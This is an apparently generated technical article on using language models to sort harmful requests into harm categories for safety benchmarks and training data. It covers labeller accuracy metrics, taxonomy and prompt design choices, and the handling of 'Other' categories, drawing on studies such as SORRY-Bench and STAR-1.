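# Using language models to sort harmful requests into categories: reliability, output formats and failure modes

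## What the labeller does and what its labels are used for

Harm-category labelling means sorting harmful requests, such as a request for a phishing email or for help making a bomb, into a fixed list of categories such as fraud, weapons and self-harm. Researchers do this when they build safety benchmarks, which are sets of requests used to test what language models refuse, and when they assemble data for training models and safety filters. These collections often contain thousands of requests, and researchers commonly use a language model, called a labeller, to sort them. The labeller's list of categories, together with any definitions, is called a taxonomy.

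Single-label sorting gives each request exactly one category, while multi-label sorting gives it every category that applies. The wording of the question determines which one the labeller does. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a paper on models trained to detect harmful content, includes a prompt for choosing one category and another that allows several. Dataset builders sometimes convert multi-label data to single-label data afterwards. Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) built *SalamahBench*, an Arabic benchmark of 8,270 harmful prompts, partly from a source that scored every prompt on eight kinds of harm. They dropped the general toxicity score and kept only the highest remaining score for each prompt.

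### Why requests need new labels

In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 open safety datasets. They found that 34 of the 59 published in 2024 took some or all of their entries from older datasets, compared with 10 of the 43 published in 2023.

Safety datasets rarely use the same list of categories. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests whether models refuse unsafe requests, tabulates the categories of earlier datasets. SimpleSafetyTests has five broad ones, such as "Illegal Items", while MaliciousInstruct has ten, some as narrow as tax fraud. AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions that later projects often reuse, has none. For *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited safety data in Hausa, Swahili and French and found at least ten category schemes that don't map straightforwardly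 onto one another. Some datasets don't label the kind of harm at all. WildGuardTrain, a large training set, labels only safety and refusal, according to *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes a safety classifier.

A simple remedy is a conversion table from old category names to new ones. This works when an old category fits wholly inside a new one, but often it doesn't fit. "Illegal activities" covers fraud, burglary and cruelty to animals, and a table can't be used to determine which of these a particular request involves. Onuoha and colleagues, who converted categories by hand, recorded an old label under two new ones when it overlapped both, and they describe such mapping as "a documented judgment, not a measurement". Abdelnasser and colleagues also used conversion tables for most of their sources. One of those sources, X-Safety, mixes kinds of harm with styles of attack, and ten of its fourteen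 categories ended up under "Others". Sorting requests more accurately requires a person or a model to read each one.

### Category, harmfulness and response

Naming the kind of harm in a request is a different task from deciding whether the request is harmful. If a labeller files a burglary request under fraud, the category is wrong but the request is still harmful. A question about how to kill a frozen computer process, filed under violent crime, is harmless and should not be in the dataset. A labeller that must choose from a list of harms will assign one to the harmless question too, unless the list has a fallback category such as "Other".

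Projects differ in how they separate judging whether a request is harmful from assigning it a category. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a paper on reading the internal states of language models, Qwen3-32B sorted requests from several benchmarks into ten categories and was instructed not to judge whether a request was appropriate. For *GLiGuard*, GPT-4.1 labelled only samples already marked "unsafe", and everything else got the label "benign" without a call to the model. Abdelnasser and colleagues had one human reviewer check whether each prompt could draw a harmful response, and another then check the category of the prompts that passed.

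Judging a model's response is a different task from judging the prompt. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compares the two on 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses from seven models. At least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe, and only 8.5% of the prompts drew a harmful response from any of the seven models. The models were open-weight and fairly small, so the percentages may not carry over to stronger ones, but they are enough to show that a prompt's label is a poor guide to whether the response will be harmful. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), annotators accordingly labelled every prompt and every response separately, using the same four categories.

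The tasks are easy to confuse because many taxonomies describe responses rather than requests. Abdelnasser and colleagues used a hazard list from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks. The version they used defines violent crimes as responses that "enable, encourage, or provide instructions for" them. A labeller that sees only the request has to predict what a compliant response would contain and then classify that response.

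### The SORRY-Bench pipeline

Xie and colleagues wanted a benchmark that tested refusal evenly across many kinds of harm. They merged the category lists of ten earlier datasets and split vague categories like "illegal activities" into specific ones such as fraud and animal-related crimes. They then had GPT-4 sort the requests from those datasets into the draft taxonomy, which eventually grew to 44 categories.

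The prompt for this step listed the categories by number under four headings, some with a few words of explanation in parentheses. Number 45 was "Others", which GPT-4 was encouraged to choose whenever it was unsure or the request was neutral or unclear. The prompt contained no worked examples. GPT-4 had to return only the index of one category after a fixed tag, so each request received a single label.

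Four authors read every request that GPT-4 put in "Others" and discussed whether the taxonomy needed a new category or a finer division of an existing one. They repeated the mapping and the review until all four agreed that no more changes were needed. This is a sensible way to find gaps in a taxonomy, but it is a weak check on the labeller, because the four never saw requests that GPT-4 had put in the wrong named category.

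Some requests fit more than one category. One request in the finished benchmark is for instructions on breaking into a house, getting into the owner's laptop and stealing passwords. It is filed under property crimes but would fit just as well under system intrusion. Xie and colleagues say one limitation is that the benchmark does not capture scenarios involving several risky categories at once, although this request comes close to being one.

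Counting the labels showed that the 3,656 requests in the mapped collection were spread very unevenly across categories. System intrusion, fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes were heavily overrepresented, while there were few requests about self-harm, animal-related crimes or violations of personal data. Self-harm requests were roughly a third as common as fraud requests. This imbalance was the main argument for building a new dataset.

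Nine graduate students and scholars took about five categories each and, after half an hour of training, looked for ten good requests per category. They could pick and rewrite any of the 3,656 labelled requests, and they wrote new ones where these ran short. Only 26 of the resulting 440 requests match an earlier dataset word for word. GPT-4's labels guided the search, but people decided which requests went into the benchmark and which categories they belonged to. The claim about the earlier datasets, however, relies on GPT-4's judgement.

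The paper reports no accuracy figure for GPT-4's mapping step, either in the main text or in the appendix that prints the prompt. Its agreement and recall figures are all for a different task, deciding whether a model's response fulfils a request, for which the team collected 7,040 human judgements. A three-to-one gap is probably too wide to be the result of ordinary labelling error, but part of it may come from how the categories are defined. The taxonomy has a separate category for promoting unhealthy behaviours, and the sample request for that category is about a website that presents anorexia and bulimia as healthy choices. MLCommons counts eating disorders as self-harm. Under that definition the self-harm count would have been higher, but the amount cannot be worked out from the published figures.

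*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) shows how an accuracy figure helps readers judge a labeller's results. It covers general benchmarks rather than safety, but it also uses a labeller to find out what existing datasets contain, in this case 54 of them. The labeller's accuracy on subject labels was 0.871 on validation data. The main finding is that 65.1% of the English samples fall outside the subjects their benchmarks advertise. An error rate of about 13% could not by itself produce a figure that large, so readers can accept the finding while doubting the exact percentage. They can't reason this way about the SORRY-Bench counts.

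### Measuring a labeller

Researchers check a labeller by comparing its output with gold labels, which are usually assigned by trained people and treated as correct. They can show the results in a confusion matrix, a table that gives the share of requests in each true category that received each label. The matrix below uses invented numbers for 200 requests, and each cell gives the count followed by its share of the row.

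| Gold label | Labelled fraud | Labelled hacking | Labelled privacy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 90 (90%) | 6 (6%) | 4 (4%) | 100 |
| Hacking | 6 (10%) | 48 (80%) | 6 (10%) | 60 |
| Privacy | 4 (10%) | 16 (40%) | 20 (50%) | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 30 | 200 |

The diagonal shows the 158 of 200 requests that the labeller got right, an accuracy of 79%. This overall figure doesn't show how much worse the labeller did on privacy. Recall is the share of a category's true members that the labeller finds, and for privacy it is 20 out of 40, or 50%. The labeller marked most of the privacy requests it missed as hacking. Precision is the share of a label's uses that are right. The labeller used "privacy" 30 times and was right 20 times, a precision of 67%. For fraud, recall and precision are both 90%.

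Kappa measures agreement between two labellers, or between a labeller and the gold labels, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the labeller had kept its totals of 100, 70 and 30 but dealt the labels out at random. It would have matched the gold label on fraud in 0.5 × 0.5 of all cases, on hacking in 0.3 × 0.35 and on privacy in 0.2 × 0.15, which comes to 0.385. If *p* is the observed agreement and *e* the agreement expected by chance, then

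kappa = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*) = (0.79 − 0.385) / (1 − 0.385) ≈ 0.66.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Correcting for chance matters most when one answer dominates. Xie and colleagues tested several automatic judges of responses, including Perspective API, Google's toxicity scorer. It correctly labelled 99.4% of the refusals but only 1.4% of the responses that fulfilled the request. People had judged about 70% of the responses to be refusals, so a judge that labels nearly every response a refusal agrees with them about 70% of the time, yet Perspective API's kappa was 0.011. Similarly, in a dataset where half the requests concern fraud, a labeller that nearly always chooses "fraud" would agree with people about half the time but have a kappa near 0.

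### What the labels are for

The simplest use of the labels is to measure how well a dataset covers each category, as SORRY-Bench does. Onuoha and colleagues did the same with converted categories and found no natively written material on self-harm or sexual content in either Hausa or Swahili.

Researchers also use the labels to filter requests. Abdelnasser and colleagues left out the category of specialised advice because automatic judges could not reliably check whether a response included the disclaimer that would make it safe. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, the labeller gave a confidence level with each label, and only requests with high-confidence labels stayed in the pool.

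Balancing means choosing requests so that each category has a set number. That last project needed 25 requests in each of ten categories, but two categories were so rare in its main sources that it had to take requests from another dataset. A balanced dataset is balanced only under its own taxonomy. SORRY-Bench, for example, has ten requests in each of its 44 categories. The core sample in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, has ten prompts for each of the 14 hazard categories of Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, drawn from SORRY-Bench where possible. SORRY-Bench supplied only eight for four of the 14, including privacy.

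Researchers can use a benchmark's labels to report a score for each category, which can reveal a weakness, such as on weapons, that a model's overall score would hide. They can also use labels to train smaller classifiers. For *GLiGuard*, GPT-4.1 assigned each unsafe sample to one of 14 categories, and the classifier was then trained on those labels.

Wrong labels do the most harm to scores by category. Errors in a count can cancel out. In the table above, fraud loses ten requests and gains ten others, so its total of 100 is correct. But its score could still change, because the requests it gains may be easier or harder to refuse than the ones it loses. In SORRY-Bench, the 56 models fulfilled an average of about 10% of harassment requests and at least 74% of requests for legal advice. With ten requests per category, one request for legal advice misfiled under harassment could raise a model's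 harassment score by ten percentage points. The overall score would not change, because it does not use the categories.

Labelling errors in one category can distort the overall result when researchers average the category scores with equal weight, as Abdelnasser and colleagues did for the share of unsafe responses. One model, ALLaM 2, averaged 8.3% on prompts in Moroccan Arabic, but only about 5.1% when the intellectual property category was left out. Nothing suggests that the labels in that category were wrong, but errors in them could have changed the average substantially.

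Scattered labelling mistakes do less harm in training data, because one wrong label among many examples has little effect on the classifier. But if the labeller regularly marks privacy requests as hacking, the classifier learns to do the same and will repeat the error on new privacy requests.

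## Writing category definitions and the labelling prompt

Setting up a labeller means deciding how many categories to offer, whether a request may have more than one, how to divide the work between model calls and how much to write about each category. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from other kinds of text, such as tweets, news reports and film reviews, so it is more useful for identifying possible problems than for estimating how often they will occur with harmful requests.

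### How many categories

Taxonomies of harm range from a handful of categories to thousands. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) merges the 12 hazards of MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark into seven categories so that each has enough training examples. *SafetyFlow* (2025) has an automatically built taxonomy of 265 subcategories for 23,446 prompts, an average of 88 each, and reports that some of its categories overlap. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on another safety classifier, has 2,940 subcategories, but its developers generated requests for each one, so no labeller had to choose among them.

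A longer list of categories can help because it names harms that a shorter one leaves out. *Aegis2.0* (2025) reports that a classifier separated safe from unsafe text better when it was trained with nine extra fine-grained categories in its prompt. The paper attributes this partly to test data that contained phishing, malware and other risks missing from the core list. The result covers only safe and unsafe verdicts, so it doesn't show whether a labeller could tell the nine categories apart.

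A longer list also gives the labeller more neighbouring categories to confuse. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, tested small open models on three political science datasets, each with a codebook that defines its categories. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 with 8 categories, 0.57 with 12 and 0.21 with 142. The texts also differed between datasets, and today's models are far stronger, so only the downward trend is likely to carry over. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, mostly had models rate sentiment on a scale. They varied eight features of the task, prompt and model, and only shortening the scale consistently improved both accuracy and stability.

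A dataset builder can merge two categories after labelling, but splitting one means labelling its requests again. This is a reason to start with narrower categories, as long as they aren't too small to use. In a pool of 3,000 requests, a category that makes up 0.5% has 15 requests, so three wrong labels can change its count by a fifth.

### One label or several

If each request gets only one label, the category counts add up to the size of the dataset, which is convenient for balancing. But the labeller then has to choose one category for requests that fit several, such as the SORRY-Bench request that combines burglary with stolen passwords. The prompt should contain a rule for such cases, such as labelling the harm the requester ultimately wants to cause. Without a rule, the labeller may put similar requests in different categories.

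Multi-label sorting avoids forcing a choice between categories, but it makes a completely correct answer harder to get. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested models on several content policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the gold label for every policy. An internal model scored highest at 52.2%, followed by gpt-5-thinking at 43.2%, while the two open gpt-oss models scored about 32%. These are moderation results from 2025, and the scoring is strict. A labeller that is right 95% of the time on each of 14 categories, with independent errors, gets all 14 right for only about 49% of requests (0.95¹⁴). For counts and scores by category, precision and recall in each category matter more than getting every label right.

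### One call or one question per category

A multi-label labeller can return all its labels in one answer or answer a separate yes/no question for each category, and neither design is clearly more accurate. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on Polish texts with 24 labels, mostly emotions, using small fine-tuned models. With an eight-billion-parameter model, separate questions gave the higher F1 on 14 labels and the single answer on the other 10, including "offensive", "vulgar" and "hurtful", the labels closest to harm categories. With a one-billion-parameter model, separate questions did better on all three of those labels.

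Asking about each category separately also takes less computation than one might expect. If each prompt puts the instructions and the text first and the category last, the software can process the shared opening once and reuse the result, a technique called prefix caching.

Yes/no questions about single categories are limiting because the labeller isn't told what the neighbouring categories cover. Halterman and Keith found no gain in accuracy from separate questions in preliminary tests, and they give this as a likely reason. A model asked only whether a drone strike is an assassination may well answer yes, because the question doesn't mention the codebook's separate category for assassinations by drone.

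Models may also answer a broader question than the one in the prompt. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) had four models judge the same texts by three separate criteria: offensive wording, hostile intent and usable instructions for harm. When the intent and instructions criteria called for different verdicts, the models often gave the same one for both. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the texts with offensive wording but only 67% of those with usable instructions. The exact rates are uncertain because the gold labels were based on GPT-4.1's scores, and people checked only a sample of them.

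A labeller with this habit would answer yes to several categories whenever a request looked harmful. If each request belongs to only one of 14 categories, even a 3% chance of a wrong yes on each of the other 13 would give about a third of requests at least one false label.

Asking for too many decisions in a single call, however, can lower accuracy. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, had eight models answer several questions about each tweet at once, such as its topic and its stance. With up to ten questions in a prompt, every model except GPT-5-nano stayed within 2.2 percentage points of its accuracy when asked one question at a time. With 25 questions, GPT-5-nano lost 15.5 points and the other seven models lost between 1.6 and 6.1. Accuracy did not fall when the researchers padded a four-question prompt with background text to the length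 of the 25-question one, so the loss came from the number of decisions rather than the length of the prompt.

Single-label sorting requires the whole list of categories in one prompt. For multi-label sorting, one call should be enough for about ten short definitions. If the definitions are long, it makes sense to ask about each category separately, as long as each question also explains which requests belong in neighbouring categories.

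### Flat lists and two-step designs

When the list of categories is long, some researchers split the labelling into two steps. The model first picks a broad category, such as crime, and a second call then offers only the subcategories of crime. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025) tries this on 17 kinds of comment that programmers make on each other's code, because a model may struggle to weigh 17 definitions at once.

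The drawback is that errors at the two steps add up. Suppose the labeller picks the right broad category for 90% of requests, and the right subcategory for 90% of those. Overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Of 1,000 requests, 100 get the wrong broad category, so the second call doesn't offer the correct subcategory. Another 90 get the right broad category but the wrong subcategory. A flat list is better if the labeller gets more than 81% of requests right with it.

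The loss in *Follow My Lead* (2025) was larger. Three models identified logical fallacies correctly in 42.2% to 44.0% of cases with an ordinary prompt, but in only 24.6% to 25.9% with a three-level procedure. Most errors arose at the second level. The models were allowed to revise earlier answers but rarely did, and then chose options that fitted the mistake. An answer counted as correct only if all three levels were right, which may explain part of the gap.

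Asking for the broad and narrow labels in one answer avoids the dead end. In *Hierarchical Text Classification Using Black Box Large Language Models* (2025), a prompt of this kind with 20 examples gave the best accuracy at the third and narrowest level, but that was only 53.2%. If every subcategory belongs to exactly one broad category, asking only for the subcategory and then looking up the broad category is simpler still. The prompt can still list the subcategories under headings, as the SORRY-Bench prompt did. Using two steps is mainly useful when the definitions are too long to show together.

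### Adding examples

The benefit of worked examples seems to depend on what else the prompt contains. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 judged user prompts for four kinds of harm, using Microsoft's published definitions and examples. Adding two more examples barely changed GPT-5's F1, which went from 0.866 to between 0.863 and 0.866, and raised DeepSeek's from 0.813 to between 0.821 and 0.824. In *Hierarchical Text Classification Using Black Box Large Language Models*, by contrast, prompts with examples did much better than prompts with none.

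The most useful examples are probably those near a boundary. The training data for *HaloGuard 1.0* paired harmful requests with harmless ones that had the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent, so that the classifier would not rely on keywords. Such pairs would also suit a labelling prompt.

The order and position of examples in the prompt can also change a model's answers. Wang and colleagues gave ten current models 25 examples each and changed only the order of the examples. Depending on the model, between 10% and 33% of answers changed in at least one of the orders tested. Moving some or all of the examples after the text to be rated changed between 13.5% and 61.5% of answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 26 points when all the examples came after the text. Examples should therefore come before the request and stay in the same order throughout a project.

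### The order and names of categories

Early chat models were very sensitive to the order of the labels in the prompt. *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT* (2023) found that ChatGPT favoured labels near the top of the list. Shuffling the labels changed about a third of its answers on three tasks and more than 85% on three others.

Current models are less sensitive to label order, but it still affects them. When Wang and colleagues reversed a list of five numbered sentiment labels, GPT-5.4 changed 8.5% of its answers, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick each changed 19.5%. The models ran without random sampling in this test, so the reversal alone accounts for the changes. In a separate test with sampling switched on, repeating the same prompt changed up to 16% of answers, and for four of the ten models the effect of order could not be distinguished from that noise. Reversing the list also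 changed the meaning of each number. Having the labeller return category names removes this source of error. These figures come from film reviews. Wang and colleagues also used datasets of hateful and offensive posts, but each had only two labels, so the size of the effect on a long list of harm categories is unknown.

A dataset builder can measure how much the order of the categories affects a model's labels without having gold labels. Halterman and Keith recommend labelling the same texts with the category list in its original order, reversed and shuffled. All four models they tested gave different answers when the order changed. A few hundred requests are enough for a first look. The requests whose labels change are worth reading, because the definitions may not separate the categories involved.

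The names of the labels may matter more than their order. *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-shot Classification* (2024) found that order had limited influence on average, although in some cases a new order lowered the score by more than 0.2. Using different names for the same labels changed the score by more than 0.1 on every dataset and model. When Halterman and Keith replaced the names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1" or swapped them between definitions, their models also did worse, which suggests that the models relied on the names at the expense of the definitions. If a taxonomy counts eating disorders as self-harm, it is safer to call the category "self-harm and eating disorders" than to mention eating disorders only in the definition.

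### Short definitions and long rule documents

HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has seven category labels but no written criteria for any of them, as Berlin and Swanda (2026) point out in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. Users have to infer what each label means from the requests filed under it. What other taxonomies call non-violent crime is spread over HarmBench's labels for illegal acts, cyber intrusion, chemical and biological harm, and copyright, and no two published taxonomies would combine these in the same way. Anyone who treats HarmBench's labels as ground truth is measuring agreement with an unwritten taxonomy. The testing tools Promptfoo and Garak both include HarmBench material, so the problem also affects people who did not choose its categories.

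Berlin and Swanda, of Cisco's AI security business, tested the opposite approach. They prepared a long rule document, which they call a constitution, for each of three categories: harassment, non-violent crime and hate speech. The harassment constitution has more than 300 lines. A language model drafts and revises the text, while a person decides what each category should cover.

Each document has ten components: metadata, a definition, key terms, the unit to be judged, a list of behaviours, a rule for doubtful cases, separate instructions for intent and content, boundaries with other categories, worked examples, and rulings on edge cases. The key terms largely determine what the labeller should flag. Harassment, for instance, requires a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour, and the labeller must not flag a conversation if any of these is missing.

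Berlin and Swanda use "intent" to mean an attempt to cause or obtain harm, and "content" to mean harmful material that appears in the conversation. A user who asks for a defamatory message about a colleague shows intent even if the model refuses. If a user asks for a summary of a forum thread and the summary repeats abuse from the thread, the conversation has harmful content but the user has not shown intent. Intent is the more useful label for a dataset of requests without responses, because the labeller doesn't have to imagine what a response would contain.

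### One request under two definitions

Berlin and Swanda's annotators disagreed about the request "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?" One of the short definitions in the study, from OpenAI's moderation service, covers content that "gives advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts". Read literally, this excludes the request, which asks for advice rather than giving it. The definition also doesn't specify whether downloading a film counts as an illicit act. Labellers could therefore defend either choosing or rejecting the non-violent crime category.

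The rule document leaves less room for interpretation. Its list of behaviours includes intellectual property theft and piracy, so the subject is covered. Its intent label covers attempts to obtain harmful content, so a request is enough. An edge-case ruling treats "How do people pirate software?" as a request for information, but the person asking about the film wants to download it. The conversation is therefore labelled yes for intent and, as long as nobody has supplied instructions, no for content.

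Even this much detail doesn't settle every case. When a user asked how people smoke meth, GPT-5.4 flagged the intent, while Claude Opus 4.6 treated the question as informational. Berlin and Swanda call the case ambiguous because the software ruling and the severity of the drug support different labels.

### Agreement under the two kinds of definition

To measure consistency, Berlin and Swanda used WildChat, a collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations. For each category they sampled 200 suspected positives and 1,000 probable negatives. Six models each labelled every conversation twice, once with a paragraph-long definition and once with the rule document. Berlin and Swanda then reweighted the results to reflect how rare each kind of harm is in ordinary traffic. The table gives the number of conversations per 1,000 on which each model disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about intent,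 first with the paragraph and then with the rule document.

| Model | Harassment | Non-violent crime | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 → 0.7 | 6.2 → 1.4 | 1.5 → 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 → 1.0 | 10.1 → 1.6 | 2.7 → 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 → 0.4 | 7.2 → 2.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 → 5.9 | 19.2 → 5.1 | 5.6 → 2.2 |
| Safeguard 20B | 15.3 → 2.8 | 11.5 → 1.8 | 1.9 → 0.9 |

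Disagreement fell in every case, by a factor of 57 for GPT-5.4 Mini on harassment. The harassment results are well outside the margin of error. The results are less certain for non-violent crime, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap for two of the five models, and for hate speech, where they overlap for three. The results for content were similar, and the highest figure fell from 66.2 to 6.8.

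GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the three GPT-5.4 models, improved but remained the weakest. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus over whether a conversation showed either intent or content, Nano flagged the conversation and Opus did not. It reacted to harmful keywords and skipped the exclusions that followed, for example by treating fictional characters as real targets. Such a labeller gets only part of the benefit of a long document. Size isn't the only factor, though, since Safeguard 20B, an open OpenAI model trained to apply written policies, came close to the larger models in most comparisons. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a set of course notes, recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens for this type of model, which looks too cautious given this result.

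The reductions probably overstate the improvement, because low disagreement is easy to achieve when a category is rare. Harassment made up 0.88% of traffic by the paper's estimate, so even two models that each flagged a different 0.88% would disagree on fewer than 18 conversations per 1,000. The rule documents contain many exclusions, and one of them left as few as 16 harassment positives in the sample, so some of the extra agreement may come from models flagging fewer conversations. Kappa would help to separate this effect from real improvement, but the published figures are raw disagreement.

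### People and models with the same document

Berlin and Swanda also compared how three human annotators and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) judged the intent of 392 HarmBench items. All six used the full rule documents. For non-violent crime, the humans were not unanimous on 301.0 items per 1,000, compared with 84.2 for the models. The differences were smaller for hate speech (23.0 against 13.5) and harassment (43.4 against 37.9, or about two of the 392 items).

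The authors think this happens because people can't keep such long documents in mind and fall back on intuition. They read all 91 cases in which the human majority and the model majority differed, and found that annotators made two recurring errors. Some assigned only one label, so they left out non-violent crime when a neighbouring category such as financial harm also fitted. Others flagged alarming wording, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without checking for the required elements.

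Much of the large gap on non-violent crime may come from the rule on piracy. Three of the four annotators in the wider study did not flag the film request, although the document lists piracy, and the study reports 100 similar cases. The human figure of 301.0 per 1,000 represents 118 items. If most of those involve piracy, half an hour of training on that rule might have closed much of the gap.

### Consistency and correctness

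Models that agree are applying a document in the same way, but their labels can still be wrong because they share a mistake or the document contains a bad rule. The first version of Berlin and Swanda's harassment document, for example, excluded political criticism of public figures. Labels based on it missed 65% of the harassment in HarmBench, as judged by the human labels, and had an F1 of 0.47. Of the 26 missed requests, 17 asked for fabricated defamatory material about named politicians, and all four annotators had marked 23 of the 26 as harassment. Several rounds of revision raised F1 to 0.65, but the labels still missed 48% of the harassment.

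To defend their method, the authors had GPT-5.4 label HarmBench under six definitions (four published taxonomies, their own paragraph and the rule document) and compared the results with human labels. For non-violent crime, the rule-document labels and the human labels agreed more closely than any other pair, while labels made under different definitions disagreed on 209 to 587 items per 1,000. This is evidence that the choice of definition matters a great deal, but weaker evidence that the rule document is correct, because the annotators had worked from it. The authors also used it to decide who was right when people and models differed. A test with experts who had not read the document would be more convincing.

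A benchmark builder may only need to apply a written definition faithfully, since readers who dislike the definition can at least read it. However, Berlin and Swanda have not released their documents, because these contain detailed descriptions of harm.

Some disagreement comes from the requests themselves, and no definition will remove it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, estimate this share by giving the labeller's instructions to two people who had no part in setting the gold labels. They warn that pushing agreement beyond what the task allows can mean fitting the annotators' biases. They worked with educational data, but the disagreements that remained in Berlin and Swanda's study look similar. The three strongest models still disagreed 191 times on WildChat when given the rule documents. In most of the cases that Berlin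 and Swanda reread, each model had cited a different rule from the same document, and the choice between the rules depended on how suspicious one was of the user.

The study covers only three categories, and each model labelled each conversation once under each definition. It did not test the ten components separately, so it is unclear whether a labeller needs all 300 lines or only the most useful 30. When Halterman and Keith removed parts of a codebook, F1 generally fell, but they used an older model with seven billion parameters. That model also did better with category names alone than with names and definitions, so it is a poor guide to current practice. Berlin and Swanda attribute most of the drop in disagreement to explicit exclusions, such as those for fiction without a real target, hostility towards an AI system and security questions with legitimate uses. A builder who has time to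 write only one page per category should probably start with those exclusions.

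## Providing for requests that fit no category

Even well-written definitions leave some requests outside every category. Most labelling prompts offer a single option for these, "Other", and dataset builders often treat everything under it the same way. This is a mistake because a labeller may choose "Other" for four different reasons.

### Four meanings of "Other"

Suppose a taxonomy covers violence, fraud, privacy and several other harms, but not dangerous medical advice. Each request in the table could end up in "Other", and the dataset builder needs to respond to each one differently.

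| Reason for choosing "Other" | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The request is harmless | "How do I shoot a portrait in low light?" | Remove it |
| It is harmful, but no category covers it | "How much of my antidepressant should I give my six-year-old?" | Keep it and consider extending the taxonomy |
| It is too unclear to judge | "How do I get it past the scanner?" | Send it to a person |
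| The labeller is unsure | "Write a text from a bank asking customers to reply with their PIN" | Label it again |

The last two cases, missing context and indecision between categories, are easy to confuse. Nobody can judge the scanner request without knowing what "it" refers to. A person may find the missing context in the source dataset or drop the request. The bank message has all the necessary context and is plainly harmful, but the labeller can't decide between fraud and privacy. A rule for choosing between those categories, or a stronger model, would settle it.

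A builder who deletes everything in "Other" loses the medical question and the bank message along with the portrait question, while one who keeps everything ends up with a harmless request in a dataset of harmful ones. SORRY-Bench let GPT-4 use category 45 for all four reasons, which was workable because four people then read every request in it.

With tens of thousands of requests, it is more practical to have the labeller record why a request fits no category. One field can record whether the request is harmful (yes, no or impossible to tell), and the category list can end with "harmful, not listed". Uncertainty needs its own field because the labeller can be unsure of any answer. A labeller that has to choose "Other" to express doubt also can't record its best guess, which is often right.

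*Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) describes a system that records doubt separately from lack of fit. Language models draft a taxonomy for a collection of texts, then test it on texts they haven't seen. In the test, a model gives each text either a category with a confidence score, from 1 (a forced guess) to 5 (an obvious fit), or the label "none" without a score. Low scores suggest weak definitions, while many "none" labels suggest gaps in the taxonomy.

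### Forced choices and encouraged fallbacks

A labeller without a fallback category must assign a category even to requests that fit none. In a pool of 5,000 requests, for example, 250 might fit no category. If the labeller puts 60 of those in privacy, which has 120 true members, the privacy count rises to 180 and precision can't exceed 67%. The builder can't easily notice the error, because the 60 requests are labelled the same way as the correct ones.

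Encouraging the labeller to use the fallback creates the opposite problem. For *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), Pramanik, Antu and colleagues had four chatbots sort Bengali social media comments into seven topics or "Other", and told them to choose "Other" when the topic was unclear. People labelled 500 of the comments under the same instructions. They chose "Other" for 291, while Gemini chose it for 390, ChatGPT for 427 and Grok for 441. People therefore gave 209 comments a named topic, while ChatGPT gave one to 73 and Grok to 59. Small topics lost the largest share of their comments. People labelled 20 comments as technology, while ChatGPT and Grok labelled two each.

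The paper attributes this to the instruction, but it didn't test a prompt without that instruction. Claude received the same instruction and chose "Other" only 169 times, far less often than people did. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), a study of answers to a German survey, also found that models used the category "non-identifiable/other" much less than human coders. A builder therefore can't tell whether a labeller will overuse or underuse the fallback without checking that particular model and prompt.

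If the labeller overuses the fallback category and the builder discards the requests placed in it, the dataset loses its hard cases. The remaining requests are openly harmful and resemble the category definitions. A benchmark made of them is a poor test of how models handle indirect or unusual requests, and its rarest categories may become too small to use.

### What STAR-1 discarded

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built *STAR-1*, a set of 1,000 examples for training reasoning models to handle harmful requests safely. They started with 529,816 instructions from 18 sources and removed duplicates and near-duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o then assigned each instruction to one or more of eight categories: harassment and hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, criminal behaviour, misinformation, privacy, and intellectual property. The prompt defined each category and told GPT-4o to return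 "Other" if none applied. The team dropped every instruction labelled "Other".

The team gives two reasons for including an option for requests that fit no category. Some instructions in the pool were not harmful, and others were borderline cases that even people might struggle to judge, such as political controversies that countries treat differently. The team wanted to train models only on requests that nearly everyone would call harmful, so it needed to filter out both kinds.

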